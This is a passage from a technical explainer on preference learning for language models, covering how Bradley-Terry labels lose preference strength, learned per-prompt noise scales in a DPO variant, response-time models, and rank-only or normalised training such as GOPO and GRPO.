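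The two obvious errors get the same share of votes, although correcting one is worth 20 times as much as correcting the other. Whitfill and Slocum use a similar pair of examples to argue against the Bradley-Terry model. In the last two rows, a developer who relied on vote shares and could make only one improvement would choose the clearer wording, although correcting the subtle error is worth three times as much. Collecting more labels would only measure the misleading shares more precisely.

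Estimating the scale by comparing prompts requires assuming that a factual error lowers the reward equally on every prompt. Prompts on which annotators react less to errors must then have noisier labels. But whether errors matter equally on all prompts is what the developer needed to find out.

#### A fixed noise scale can still be insufficient

Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for noisy labels, where an answer worth $u_1$ beats one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. If the answers are worth 1 and 0.01 on one prompt and 0.01 and 0.0001 on another, the better answer wins 99% of the time on both, although the gain is 100 times as large on the first. The possible loss grows to a factor on the order of $m$.

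This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with $r = \log u$. Multiplying all the values on one prompt by 100 adds $\log 100$ to each $r$ on that prompt, so the labels don't determine the prompt's offset. Offsets didn't matter when the aim was to maximise the expected value of $r$, but they matter here because the aim is to maximise the expected value of $u = e^r$. The standard reply therefore also requires choice probabilities to depend on differences in the quantity the developer wants to maximise.

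#### Learning the noise scale

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to learn a scale for each prompt from rated preference strengths. The main version of their loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d - \tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $d$ is DPO's predicted margin, $k$ the rated strength and $\tau$ a constant that converts ratings into reward.

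They prove under what conditions known strengths would determine $q(x)$ if the values inside the logistic function were also known, and show that one comparison is never enough. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and A beats B with a required margin of 1, B beats C with 1, and A beats C with 3. Call the corresponding values inside the logistic function $s_{AB}$, $s_{BC}$ and $s_{AC}$. The reward differences cancel in $s_{AB} + s_{BC} - s_{AC}$, leaving $(3-1-1)/q(x)$, which determines $q(x)$. If the last margin were 2, the sum would be zero for every $q(x)$, so it could not determine $q(x)$.

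Most prompts in their data have only one pair of answers, so they train a small network to predict the scale from the prompt and limit its output to between 0.5 and 2. They say the scale may reflect errors in the models used to fit it as well as uncertainty among annotators.

A version that also corrects for answer length won 68% of comparisons against DPO on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, its length-corrected win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These gains combine the effects of rated strengths, length correction and the learned scale, so they don't show that estimating the noise helped.

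#### Response times and the unit of measurement

Response times offer another way to separate the strength of a preference from noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without assumptions about the noise in choices, provided the times meet a certain condition. The drift-diffusion model also gives the strength of the preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that caution, the boundary $b$ in this model, depends on the task as well as the person.

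Suppose annotators choose the better answer 88.1% of the time on each of two prompts, but take an average of 4 seconds on one and 16 seconds on the other. From the choices alone, we can infer only the product of $b$ and the drift speed $v$, which is 1 for both prompts. Using the formula for average time given earlier, we get $v = 0.44$ for the faster decision and 0.22 for the slower one, so the first preference is twice as strong.

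This calculation assumes that the random part of the walk is equally large on both prompts. If the drift, the boundary and the random part all double, choices and response times stay the same. Response times can correct for differences in caution, but comparing the prompts still requires an assumption about a common unit. Money provides such a unit directly, if people's stated amounts are reliable.

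### Keeping or discarding the sizes

Zhao and colleagues don't think every label needs a number. They cite a result from voting theory that limits the loss to a constant factor when the number of numerical questions is proportional to only $(\log m)^2$. Annotators could flag especially bad answers or say how strong some of their preferences are. They could also call a tie unless one answer is much better. This removes small style improvements from the data, but it works only where such a coarse measure of success is enough.

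*GOPO* (2026) instead trains the policy using only the ranks of the answers, because reward models learn from ordinal labels and the sizes of their scores may therefore be unreliable. This protects against misleading margins, but an improvement of 10 counts the same as one of 0.5 whenever the ranks are the same.

GRPO can also lose the size of the margin between answers, even with accurate scores, because it usually divides the relative rewards by the group's standard deviation. With two answers per prompt, the rewards become +1 and −1 whether the margin was 10 or 0.5. A developer who collects willingness-to-pay judgments would have to leave out this division for the amounts to affect which prompt gets priority.
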